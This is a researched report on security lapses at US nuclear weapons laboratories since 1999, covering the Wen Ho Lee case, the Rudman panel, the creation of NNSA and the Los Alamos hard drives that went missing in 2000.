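# Security lapses at US nuclear weapons laboratories since 1999

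## The weapons laboratories, their overseers and the reforms of 1999

The United States government owns the laboratories and factories that design and build its nuclear weapons, and it hires universities and companies to run them under the oversight of the US Department of Energy (DOE). In 1999, after press reports that China had obtained the design of an American warhead from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the department rewrote many of its security rules, and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within the department to manage the weapons sites. Serious lapses still followed. Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives in 2000 and reported disks missing in 2004, classified documents turned up in a private home in 2006, and three peace activists reached the wall of a uranium storage building in Tennessee in 2012. Any explanation of these lapses has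 to start with how the weapons complex worked in 1999 and what that year's reforms were meant to fix.

### Laboratories, plants and contractors

Three laboratories design US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts, such as those that arm and fire the weapon. Los Alamos is responsible for the largest share of the stockpile, roughly 85 percent according to the December 1999 grand jury *Indictment* of one of its scientists in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico. The country had stopped test explosions in 1992, so designers relied on computer codes that simulate a detonation and on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, which made much of what the laboratories guard very easy to copy.

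The Y-12 production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes weapon parts from highly enriched uranium and stores the metal. It also holds classified drawings, but the worst thing that could happen there is the theft or sabotage of the uranium, so the plant needs fences, alarms and armed guards. A thief would have to carry the uranium past those guards, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and its owner may not notice for years.

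Nearly everyone at these sites works for a contractor. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a small group of outsiders, counted 34,190 contract employees across the weapons complex in its *Findings* (1999), including 7,500 at Sandia, 6,900 at Los Alamos, 6,400 at Livermore and 5,500 at Y-12. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and the defense company Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. Defenders of this arrangement, including the advisory board, said its terms of employment attracted first-rate scientists. Critics pointed out that the university had not had to compete for its contract since 1943 and said that the arrangement gave the laboratories political protection and little supervision. Los Alamos physicists were employees of the university, so the Department of Energy controlled the laboratory mainly through its contract. Federal assessors wrote in 1998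 that, short of ending a contract, they could see no adequate system of penalties and rewards for day-to-day security.

On paper, the chain of command ran from the Secretary of Energy to the head of defense programs at headquarters, then to a field office in Albuquerque and a small area office beside the laboratory. From there it passed through the contract to the university, the laboratory's director, a division leader and the physicist. In practice it had many more branches. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), in its full report, counted about 1,300 federal employees in the Albuquerque office, some 70 in the Los Alamos area office and close to 5,000 at headquarters, where several program offices each oversaw their own part of a laboratory's work. Until early 1999, Sandia answered to nine separate DOE security organizations. Senior officials usually answered "It depends"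 when the board's investigators asked them to whom they reported, according to the board's chapter *Management and Planning*.

### What counts as a secret, and as a loss

Most of what a weapons designer handles is Restricted Data, a category that Congress defined by law. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of such material to produce energy. This information is Restricted Data unless the government removes it from the category. A document is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and as Secret if the damage could be serious.

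An employee who works with weapon designs needs a Q clearance, which DOE grants after a background investigation, and a reason to know the specific information. By the 1990s the clearance requirement had weakened. DOE's Inspector General found in 1990 and 1991 that one weapons laboratory had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who didn't need classified information. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board learned that some managers had given staff clearances to shorten their walk from the car.

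Classified papers and disks belong in a locked safe, a vault or a vault-type room. A vault-type room is a secured room where cleared staff may both store and use classified material. This is convenient for people who work with such material all day, but anyone who can enter the room may be able to reach a great deal of it at once.

In this report, a lapse is a failure to protect classified material or a protected site as the rules require, whether or not harm follows. A compromise is the exposure of classified information to someone without authority to have it. In 1999 officials told the advisory board about an unsecured safe full of Restricted Data in a part of a laboratory that foreign nationals frequented. Guards had not checked it since August 1998. This was a lapse, although a mid-level official reportedly denied it on the ground that the lock had to be jiggled before the door would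 open. It was also a compromise only if an unauthorized person had looked inside, and opening an unlocked safe leaves no record. In most incidents since 1999, investigators could likewise establish the lapse but had to guess whether there had been a compromise.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

The scare of 1999 began with a secret Chinese document, dated 1988, that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) obtained in 1995. It contained design information on the W88, the newest American warhead, which sits on the Trident submarine missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair last updated in 2006, the "walk-in" who brought the document was acting under the direction of Chinese intelligence, so the document's purpose was unclear. DOE's intelligence office began an inquiry, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) opened a case in September 1995. Both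 soon focused on Los Alamos and one suspect there, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born engineer and American citizen who wrote simulation codes in the weapons design division, the X Division.

The search was narrow, although the leak could have had many sources. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that numerous government and military bodies had held technical information on the W88 since at least 1983. The FBI had one or two agents on the case in 1996. In January 1999, its Albuquerque field office questioned whether Lee was the right man, partly because he had passed a DOE lie detector test the month before. FBI agents nonetheless told him in March that he had failed it, and pressed him to confess to espionage. Los Alamos dismissed him on March 8, 1999, for violating security rules. A later internal review for the Justice Department, by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that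 DOE had initially made "misleading representations" about Lee and that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime."

By then, however, agents had searched his office and found something else. Los Alamos divided its computers into partitions. Staff with Q clearances did classified work in the secure partition, labeled red. The open partition, labeled green, was for unclassified work, and its users needed no clearance. Scientists had good reason to move unclassified results from red to green, and anyone with a Q clearance could mark a file as unclassified and send it across.

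According to the indictment from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Lee did this in 1993 and 1994 with weapon design codes, input files describing the dimensions and materials of particular weapons, and the physical data the codes depend on. He then copied files from the open side to portable tapes, and made one more tape in 1997. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* gives the total as 806 megabytes on ten tapes, roughly 400,000 pages, copied in nearly 40 hours of downloading spread over 70 days. Agents recovered three of the tapes. DOE inspectors at a weapons laboratory had warned in 1986 of the gap Lee used, which let an authorized user declassify a file without detection and move it from the secure partition to the open one.

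A grand jury charged Lee with 59 counts on December 10, 1999. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence, because prosecutors alleged that he had meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The other 20 were for unlawfully gathering and keeping defense information, and each carried a maximum of ten years. Prosecutors did not accuse him in any count of giving anything to anyone. When his lawyers demanded to know which nation he had meant to help, prosecutors named eight governments, including those of Australia and Switzerland, on the theory that he had wanted material for job applications.

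The case weakened through the summer of 2000, when it emerged that the laboratory had kept the files under a looser label, "Protect As Restricted Data", when Lee copied them, and that the government had assigned them higher classifications only after his dismissal. John Richter, a senior weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available and that the real value lay in the test data. The FBI's lead witness admitted that he had testified inaccurately about Lee's conduct at the first bail hearing. Lee said that he had made backup copies in case the laboratory changed its computer system or the system crashed, and that colleagues moved files in the same way. Others at Los Alamos agreed that such transfers were common, particularly after the laboratory split its network in December 1994, though most of Lee's own transfers came before the split.

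The case against Lee ended on September 13, 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count, the 57th, which concerned a single tape. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records his admission that he had used an unsecure computer to put a file relating to the national defense on "Tape L", had known he was not allowed to have the tape outside the X Division's perimeter, and had kept it willfully. The government dropped the other 58 counts. Judge James Parker sentenced Lee to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, most of them in solitary confinement, and told him that he had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions in which the government had held him before trial. Parker also said that Lee had faced some risk of conviction by a jury and that 278 days was not an unjust term for the offense.

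In *Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno on Today's Guilty Plea*, Reno (2000) defended the plea bargain as the best chance of learning what had happened to the seven missing tapes, and added that a trial might have forced the government to reveal nuclear secrets in open court. The Department of Justice stood by all 59 counts in its *Statement for the Record*, which officials later gave to Congress. Lee said that he had thrown the tapes away in January 1999. FBI agents dug through a public landfill in New Mexico late in 2000 but reportedly did not find them.

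The copying was never in serious dispute, as Parker remarked, but Lee's reasons for it were. The government proved one instance of willful retention of defense information but no espionage, and it never connected Lee with the W88 document. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in that document to one of the organizations that assembled the finished weapon, which may have included Sandia, Lockheed Martin and the Navy. The case exposed a grave lapse at Los Alamos but did not settle whether there had been a compromise.

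### How much had China obtained?

On May 25, 1999, a bipartisan House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published a declassified report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile. The committee said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own."

The intelligence agencies had already reached a milder conclusion. In their damage assessment of April 1999, they agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its program. But they could not tell whether China had actual blueprints, noted that it had also learned from open publications and its own research, and saw no apparent modernization of the Chinese missiles then in service. Four scholars at Stanford University went further in December 1999. One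 of them, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, judged the committee's allegations of theft "largely unsupported" and wrote that it had either greatly overstated the consequences or failed to describe them. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had toured Chinese weapons sites, argued that China had made its main advances on its own. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that its important findings rested on classified evidence that the critics had not seen.

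An outsider cannot settle that last point. The advisory board, which could see the classified evidence, agreed with the intelligence agencies and rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. The board's judgment is probably the best one publicly available. The Cox Report's political effect did not depend on its accuracy, though, and by the summer of 1999 few people in Congress were defending the way DOE kept its secrets.

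### The Rudman panel

In March 1999 President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Its chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman, formed a panel of four with Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, the physicist Sidney Drell and the banker Stephen Friedman. The panel had 90 days and no mandate to decide whether any particular person had spied. According to the board, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses after promising not to name them, reviewed more than 700 documents, and visited Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia, Oak Ridge (home of Y-12) and the Pantex plant in Texas.

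Much of the panel's work was reading earlier reports. Rudman told senators that more than 100 reports on DOE had appeared in 20 years and that officials had ignored them, according to the American Institute of Physics. The panel's appendix, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Chronology of Security Analysis Reports of DOE, 1980-1999*, begins with a September 1979 audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The audit found that Los Alamos had mistakenly declassified sensitive weapon design information and that the papers had ended up in a library open to the public. Later entries cover weak clearances, badly labeled computer disks, untracked nuclear material and unscreened foreign visitors.

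The panel found the same defects still in place. The laboratories had systems of document control so weak that they periodically declared thousands of documents lost, and counterintelligence officers who did the job part-time. Physical protection was better. The panel found some of the most advanced security technology in the world at these sites, and few cases in which an intruder could have forced a way in. (Here it may have been a little too comfortable. It also reported that cuts in the early and middle 1990s had reduced the number of protective officers by 40 to 50 percent.)

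The panel blamed both the structure of DOE and its culture. So many offices claimed a share of authority that no one could be held to account when something went wrong. The panel also described scientists who resented rules made by administrators with little understanding of their work, and managers whose attitude to security ranged from grudging accommodation to "smug disregard." High turnover linked the two problems, because DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years and officials who disliked a reform had learned to wait for its author to leave. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis, for instance, drew up a list of security measures in late 1996, and the department dropped them after he left. The panel concluded that DOE was "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself."

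This is a strong conclusion to draw from three months of confidential interviews, and the panel's comparisons with other agencies do little to support it. The panel cited NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency as agencies that did good science with respectable security, and it called the contrast with DOE "a controlled experiment of a sort." Neither agency designs nuclear weapons or supervises three large weapons laboratories. The panel most admired the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites and managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers, but it conceded that a satellite builder and a weapons laboratory do different work. The many ignored reports are much better evidence because they show the same faults recurring under successive administrations, whatever the cause.

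The panel offered Congress and the president two reorganizations. The first would move the weapons work into a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, whose director would report only to the Secretary of Energy. The second would take the agency out of DOE and have it report to the president, as NASA does. In both versions, the director would serve a fixed term of at least five years, and the agency would have its own lawyers, inspector general, personnel office, budget line, and chiefs of security and counterintelligence. The agency would have no ties to the DOE field offices, and contractors would continue to run the laboratories. The panel stated no preference between the two versions and ruled out a transfer to the Department of Defense.

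It also warned that new lines of authority "almost certainly" would not be enough, because security depended most on the daily habits of the people in the laboratories. Drell was more hopeful when he testified in June. *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (American Institute of Physics, 1999) quotes him as saying that excellent science and excellent security were "not an either/or proposition", and that the panel's structural changes could and should bring the two into balance.

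### The reforms, one by one

In April 1997 the FBI told DOE that its counterintelligence, the work of detecting and frustrating foreign spies, left the laboratories highly vulnerable. DOE spent only $2.3 million on counterintelligence that year. The first reform came in February 1998, before the scandal, when Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61. It gave the department an Office of Counterintelligence with direct access to the Secretary and a senior FBI official, Edward Curran, at its head. Curran produced 46 recommendations by July, but DOE did not send the laboratories its plan for carrying out the directive until March 4, 1999, more than a year after the president had signed it. The panel took the delay as a sign that the department was "still unconvinced of Presidential authority." The counterintelligence budget did grow, from $7.6 million in 1998 to $15.6 million in 1999,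 and Bill Richardson, who had become Secretary of Energy in August 1998, asked for twice that for 2000.

Polygraph tests were part of the same effort, aimed at insiders who already had clearances and whom physical barriers would not stop. DOE accepted the tests only after the National Security Advisor and the Director of Central Intelligence intervened. The department first considered testing more than 5,000 people, cut the number to about 1,000 in October 1999, and cut it again to about 800 in December. The Lee case cast doubt on the method. DOE's examiners had passed him in December 1998, but the FBI later reinterpreted the same test as a failure. In his plea agreement, both sides recognized that any future polygraph might be open to conflicting readings.

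On April 2, 1999, Richardson ordered the three laboratories to stop work on the computers that held weapon secrets, and acknowledged that computer security had been lax. The measures that followed became known as the Nine-Point Plan. They were meant mainly to keep an insider from moving classified files to an unclassified system or carrying them out on portable media, as Lee had done. DOE's orders that spring covered training, continual monitoring for improper use, and tighter control of disk drives that could take files out of a classified system.

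They also required a warning on every screen that the government might search the machine. The FBI had believed it needed a warrant to search Lee's office computer because the laboratory displayed no such warning. Lee had signed a waiver in 1995 that allowed a search, but a counterintelligence official had failed to find it.

It is hard to say how far the computer measures had progressed. In June 1999 the panel reported that an employee could still copy weapon secrets to a tape and walk out with it in a pocket. By January 2000 DOE's head of security considered it almost impossible for an employee to transfer secrets from a classified to an unclassified system. Congress had meanwhile declined to approve most of the extra money the department wanted for computer security; one member said the appropriators wanted to see better management first. Some of the computer ports at Los Alamos that the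 plan should have closed were still open in 2006.

The head of security's post was itself one of the reforms. Many offices shared responsibility for protecting the laboratories, each with its own budget, so in May 1999 Richardson announced a "security czar" who would answer directly to him. He chose Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force general who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces, and planned to combine about $800 million of security spending in one budget. The panel doubted that this would work. Habiger needed approval from a new Field Management Council before he could issue policy. He had no seat on the council, and most of its members were the program managers whom his policy would bind. Rudman was blunter a year later, speaking of "hiring four-star generals and putting a bunch of fig leaves up" in Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

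Richardson created the Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance to work alongside the security czar. It would inspect the sites and report directly to the Secretary, rather than through the managers whose work it examined. Previously, the people who ran security had also been the main judges of it. When a DOE inspection in May 1999 found serious deficiencies at Livermore in computer security, visitor controls and the protection of nuclear material, two members of the House asked why the department's managers had not found them first. The new office had no authority to fix the problems it found, and its influence would depend on how willing each Secretary was to listen.

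### An agency within a department

Each of these measures was the work of one Secretary or one president, and a successor could let it lapse. The panel expected that to happen, and this was the main argument for a law.

Richardson at first resisted a separate weapons agency inside DOE. In May 1999 three senators drafted an amendment to create one, and the Senate's leaders withdrew it after he threatened to recommend a veto. He feared a new fiefdom beyond his control, and he urged senators not to "build a Berlin Wall between our science and defense programs." In July, after the panel had reported, he accepted a semi-autonomous agency so long as it remained under him, and the Senate approved one by 96 votes to 1. The version that Congress passed in September, as part of the annual defense authorization act, went further than he liked. It created NNSA from March 1, 2000, under an administrator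 who would also be an under secretary of the department. The Secretary could direct the administrator but, as Senator Carl Levin read the text, could not directly control the administrator's staff.

Clinton signed the act on October 5, 1999, but in his signing statement he took back much of the independence it had given NNSA. He called the reorganization the most troubling part of the law, and told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself "until further notice" and to direct all of NNSA's personnel. Richardson's plan for the new agency, which he sent to Congress in January 2000, also limited its independence. A number of DOE officials, including those in charge of security and counterintelligence and some field managers, would "serve concurrently" in the matching NNSA posts, an arrangement people in Washington called dual-hatting.

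Richardson defended the plan on practical grounds, arguing that time was short, the programs needed continuity, and a new administration would arrive within a year and want its own people. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee, led by Representative Mac Thornberry, answered that the plan would "violate key provisions of the law." The new agency was meant to free the laboratories from DOE's tangle of staff offices. If the department's counterintelligence chief was also NNSA's, the same people would still be giving the orders. Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security* (2000) gives two examples from that April: all of NNSA's lawyers came under DOE's general counsel, and DOE's chief information officer, John Gilligan, was also responsible for NNSA's computer security.

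The term caused some confusion because the Rudman panel had also recommended a dual hat, but meant only that the agency's director should hold the rank of under secretary, which would give the agency more weight in the department. It had wanted separate staffs for legal work, security and counterintelligence that answered to the agency's director, the opposite of what Richardson did. On that reading, the House panel had the stronger argument. But one of its own members, Representative John Spratt, fairly objected that his colleagues had never asked whether the law was workable, though he agreed that the plan fell short of it. A Secretary who answers to the president for nuclear weapons but may give orders to only one person in the agency that looks after them is in an awkward position, and dual-hatting was one way out of it.

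NNSA opened on schedule with about 2,000 employees transferred from the rest of DOE, but it had no administrator of its own. In May, Clinton nominated General John Gordon, the deputy director of the CIA. According to the Arms Control Association's *Latest Los Alamos Security Debacle Prompts Hearings on DOE* (2000), the Senate confirmed him on June 14, two weeks after the reforms faced their first test, when senior officials learned that two hard drives were missing from a vault at Los Alamos.

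## The missing hard drives at Los Alamos in 2000

The two drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), scientists and engineers whom the government can send anywhere in the world to deal with a nuclear accident or a terrorist's bomb. The team dates from 1974 and gives technical help to the FBI, which investigates nuclear threats inside the United States. Its members come from the weapons laboratories and related sites, mostly as volunteers, and a deployment may involve five advisers or several dozen people. Team members look for the device, identify it, help to disable it and pack it for removal, according to Baker and Hamilton's (2000) official review of the incident, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*.

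The team has to know how a weapon is built to disable it safely. The drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted a laptop, because team members were on call around the clock and had to be ready to fly with their toolkit to wherever the bomb was. They had taken the drives out of the laboratory many times without losing track of them. The data could have helped someone design a weapon. Senator Jon Kyl pointed out at a hearing on June 14 that it could also have helped a terrorist booby-trap a stolen weapon against the team's methods.

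### From the January audit to the photocopier

The toolkit was kept in a vault in the X Division, where Wen Ho Lee had worked. Los Alamos last formally audited the drives in early January 2000, when it checked much of its classified material after the computer date change. The only evidence of their whereabouts after that is what team members remembered. One told investigators about seeing and touching the drives on April 7. Another had looked through the kit on April 27 and did not recall seeing them, but was confident that he or she would have reacted if they had been gone.

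When Eugene Habiger, DOE's security czar, testified on June 14, he still treated the April 7 sighting of the drives as certain (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Loss of National Security Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2001). A week later, the FBI's working theory was that the drives had disappeared at the end of March, which would mean the April 7 witness was mistaken. Orr's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* gives the date as March 28. John Browne, the laboratory's director, told senators that neither April sighting gave him much confidence (*Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2000).

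On the evening of May 7, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, two team members asked the emergency operations center to let them into the evacuated building. They wanted to move the toolkit somewhere safer so that they could still respond to a national emergency if the laboratory burned. They found the two drives missing, replaced them with backups, locked the vault and took the kit away. They did not tell the senior managers, who were at the emergency center all night. The laboratory closed the next day and began to reopen on May 22. Senator Wayne Allard noted at the hearing that Habiger had visited on May 19 and heard nothing about the drives.

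Team members resumed the search when they returned to work, and on May 31 they told X Division managers that the drives were missing. Browne found out on the afternoon of June 1, and the laboratory faxed DOE at 5:07 p.m. Over the following days, staff repeatedly searched safes, vaults and offices, and security officers questioned 85 people in more than 200 interviews. The FBI joined the effort the next week.

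On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the X Division's security perimeter but outside the vault, according to Baker and Hamilton. The Project On Government Oversight's *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos* (2002) quotes a newspaper account that puts the copier in another part of the vault, which seems to be an error. Searchers had been through the area more than once, so officials suspected that someone had put the drives back, according to Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000). One official told the Los Angeles Times that the person had probably been afraid to come forward. But Baker and Hamilton found no proof either that someone had returned the drives or that they had been there all along.

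The drives were therefore out of the laboratory's control for almost six weeks, from May 7 to June 16, and quite possibly for five months. The five months are counted from the January audit, the laboratory's last reliable check. Counting from the FBI's date in March gives about eleven weeks.

### The eight-hour rule

The rules at the time required staff who noticed the loss to report it within eight hours to the laboratory's associate director for nuclear weapons and its director of security. A directive from Secretary Richardson also required the laboratory to inform DOE within eight hours. Browne learned of the loss more than three weeks after staff noticed it.

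Some employees nevertheless told Baker and Hamilton that nobody had broken the rule. NEST members from Los Alamos had gone to an exercise at Livermore in the first week of May and might have taken the drives with them. On this view, the drives were not really "missing" until May 30, when staff established that they had not been sent to another laboratory. Security officials confirmed the loss on May 31, so a report on June 1 was in time. None of the employees in these discussions was under suspicion.

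This argument has some merit. Habiger testified that there had been a lot of confusion in late April over who would go to Livermore and what equipment they would take. On June 5 he was still unsure enough to send DOE and FBI investigators to look there. But the laboratory's managers dismissed the argument as unfounded, saying that the eight hours had begun on May 7, when the staff knew something was wrong. The security office denied ever supporting any other reading.

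DOE's manual supports the managers. It required anyone who knew of a loss "or potential compromise" to report it immediately, and two missing drives full of weapon data were at least a potential compromise. The fire kept the team from searching for two weeks, but they could still have reported the loss by telephone. Baker and Hamilton were more troubled that employees could regard a three-week delay as good security, because such employees either did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

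### What the rules required for Secret material

At the June hearing, Senator Richard Shelby asked whether scientists had to sign for disks they took from the vault. The people who used the vault most did not have to sign.

The drives had three layers of protection. About 8,000 people had badges for the security area around the Administration Building, and about 1,300 of them, including guards and firefighters, could also enter the X Division. The vault's access list had 83 people, 57 of whom needed an escort. The other 26 could go in alone during the day and take what they wanted without signing anything. The laboratory had to record a removal only when an item left all three layers.

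Representative Fred Upton reported in the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000) that roughly half of the 26 people on the access list, including the vault's custodian, were not on the team and had no need to know what was on the drives. The laboratory had also failed to change the vault's combination since 1996, although the rules required a new one whenever the access list changed. Some people who had left the programs may therefore still have been able to open the vault.

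The rules had once been much stricter. Glenn Podonsky (2000), who ran the Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, the inspection office Richardson had set up in 1999, wrote in *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* that ten years earlier DOE had numbered every Secret and Top Secret item, tracked it from creation to destruction, and taken regular inventories. DOE dropped these controls in stages, following a government-wide move toward common standards. In February 1991 it stopped requiring formal accountability for Secret information unrelated to weapon design or nuclear material production. It did the same in May 1992 for Secret Restricted Data, the category that covered the drives, and in January 1998 for Top Secret information. Los Alamos objected to the 1992 change but applied it in 1993.

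Cost was a large part of the reason Los Alamos did not keep a full inventory of its Secret Restricted Data. In *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, Browne (July 2000) put the laboratory's holdings at about 6 million classified items. He estimated that listing all the Secret Restricted Data again would cost at least $60 million, and maintaining the system about $25 million a year. *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, 2000) pointed out that a laboratory without such a system could not tell whether an item was missing or who had last had it. At Livermore, too, only about 5,000 of about a million classified documents were in a formal accountability system. The rules also dated from when records were kept on paper, and counted a hard drive as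 one document even if it held as much information as thousands.

In March 1999, the directors of all three weapons laboratories asked DOE to restore accountability for Secret and Top Secret weapon data, and the Rudman panel called for better document control that June. Habiger had visited the X Division and, by his own count, issued almost 30 new security policies in nine months, but he had not changed the vault's procedures. He told senators that the same procedures applied across the federal government and that the 26 people handled similar data in their offices every day. In Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives*, he said he had seen no reason to propose a change because "there was no human failure prior to May."

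The lax rules help to explain why Podonsky's inspectors had rated security at Los Alamos "Satisfactory", the highest of three grades, at the end of 1999, after a year of scrutiny. Browne counted 19 DOE inspections since 1994 that had covered vault operations. They had produced two findings, neither of which concerned signing out material. Inspectors checking a vault against the rules would not have reported a missing sign-out sheet if the rules did not require one.

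### The directive of June 19

Three days after the drives reappeared, Richardson ordered the weapons laboratories to record when people entered and left their vaults, review vault procedures, and encrypt certain high-capacity media. The directive also called for an inventory of electronic media containing certain kinds of information. On June 21, NNSA's security office told the sites to put media that held compilations of weapon design and test data into a formal accountability system. This partly restored the rules of 1992, but only for some of the disks, drives and similar portable devices that hold classified data. In July, DOE was still working out how to restore accountability for other Secret weapon data.

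Los Alamos had started tightening security before the directive arrived. It began logging visits to all 96 of its vaults, cut the access lists and put bar codes on about 65,000 portable storage devices. An inventory soon showed that two old floppy disks were not where they had been in 1998, and staff found them attached to a paper report.

Representative Bart Stupak complained that the bar codes would let the laboratory count its disks but not show who had them, while his local public library could tell who had its books. His criticism was fair, though regular counts would have revealed the loss earlier. A bigger limitation was that none of these measures would stop an authorized person from making a copy, as Podonsky's office acknowledged. Encryption offered more protection, because a lost drive would be of little use to anyone without the key, but DOE still had to tell the laboratories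 how to do it.

### The Baker-Hamilton review

On June 13 Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to examine the incident. They interviewed dozens of people and visited Los Alamos and Sandia, but avoided the employees under suspicion so they would not interfere with the FBI. Their September 25 report therefore described the conditions in which someone could lose such drives, but could not explain how this loss had happened.

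The two men found no evidence that any DOE policy, or the lack of one, had caused the loss. They considered the rules for classified information rigorous and thorough, but worried mainly that there were too many. The rules also changed often, sometimes within a single part of the laboratory and without consultation. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

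Podonsky's office had reached almost the opposite conclusion in June, describing the requirements in DOE's main order on information security as "very general and vague." Both conclusions can be right, since DOE had thousands of pages of orders but required very little of a person taking a drive from a vault. Podonsky's office was closer to right about the drives, because the existing rules had left out most of what Baker and Hamilton recommended: sign-out procedures, bar codes and an end to sharing vaults between programs. The team had shared its vault with another Los Alamos program. Baker and Hamilton also wrote that taking the drives from the vault without accounting for them had clearly violated procedure. This is hard to reconcile with Browne's testimony that nobody had to record a removal within the security area, unless they meant only the general duty to keep classified material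 under control.

Officials disagreed about who was responsible for the team's security. Some DOE officials who oversaw the team thought the laboratory's management was, while the acting head of defense programs at NNSA said his own office was. The laboratory's managers thought it was mainly DOE's job, especially now that DOE had a security czar, and its security staff believed the team was "special" and exempt from their normal oversight. The contract gave the responsibility to the University of California, but a former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories, a scientist with decades of experience in nuclear weapons, did not know this. On June 16, the day the drives turned up, NNSA finally wrote to Browne to confirm that Los Alamos was responsible for the security of all programs there unless told otherwise.

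The review also identified a weakness in the government's classification rules, which protected a collection of documents at the level of the most sensitive one, however many it contained. Officials told Baker and Hamilton that each document on the drives was correctly marked Secret, which they did not dispute. But storing so many documents on one small device increased the risk, because a thief could carry them all away in a pocket instead of having to take them from many safes. Baker and Hamilton recommended classifying such collections by their combined sensitivity and encrypting them. They also suggested that the team consider receiving its data over secure links in the field, which would remove the need to carry drives.

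They were most concerned about the mood at Los Alamos after the Lee case. In August they met members of the team and of the X Division, who described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices, interrogations before a grand jury, and colleagues taking second mortgages to pay lawyers. One said that DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff a few years earlier to report more violations, then "started coming after us" when the numbers rose. Another proposed an amnesty with a reasonable punishment for anyone who told the truth about the drives. The staff spoke two months into a criminal investigation, so their accounts are weak evidence of how frightened the two team members had been on May 7. But Richardson (2000), in *Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, had suggested in June that someone might have made a mistake and been "terrified to come forward", knowing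 how seriously DOE now took security.

Baker and Hamilton therefore called for an end to "zero tolerance", the policy on security violations that Richardson had announced in 1999. They argued that people who expect prison for a mistake will hide it, which prevents it from being corrected. They said that DOE should still not ignore violations and that crimes should be prosecuted. Browne had made a similar point to the House in July. Los Alamos had recorded about 40 security incidents a year, most of them minor and reported by the staff involved, and he said that he would be suspicious of a much lower number. He nonetheless kept a laboratory-wide goal of zero violations, and told the House that he had dismissed three employees and suspended four for serious violations since becoming director in 1997. Richardson was less worried about deterring reports. He told senators that some people had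 criticized him for being too tough, but that toughness was obviously what the department needed.

The review opposed the security czar for a different reason. Habiger controlled security policy and budgets but was outside the chain of managers who ran the laboratory and the team. Baker and Hamilton thought his office was a convenient place to put responsibility for security without the matching authority, and that it let everyone else assume, as the managers at Los Alamos had, that security was his job. They wanted NNSA's administrator to hold both the responsibility and the authority and pass them down through each manager to the individual employee, with a separate office inspecting the results. In June, Deputy Secretary T. J. Glauthier had defended offices like Habiger's by arguing that programs do not do their best work when left to run themselves. That is a good argument for independent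 inspectors, which DOE already had in Podonsky's office, but a weaker one for a czar who writes policy from outside the line of command.

Richardson himself soon worried about going too far. In a memorandum of January 18, 2001, two days before the new administration took office, he suspended draft security policies until a conference had studied their effect on the laboratories' science (Richardson 2001, *Response to Interim Assessment of Science and Security at DOE Laboratories*).

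### How the inquiries ended

By June 21, 2000, the FBI had confirmed that the recovered drives were the missing ones and had found fingerprints on their wrappings and around the copier. Agents were focusing on a handful of X Division employees who had given conflicting statements. A grand jury in New Mexico had begun to hear evidence. A Justice Department official told News On 6 that prosecutors often use grand juries in such cases because witnesses testify under oath and can face charges if they lie.

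The FBI closed its investigation in January 2001, after seven months, without establishing who had moved the drives. It found no evidence that outsiders were involved or that anyone had compromised the data, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). A year later the U.S. Attorney's office closed the case without charging anyone.

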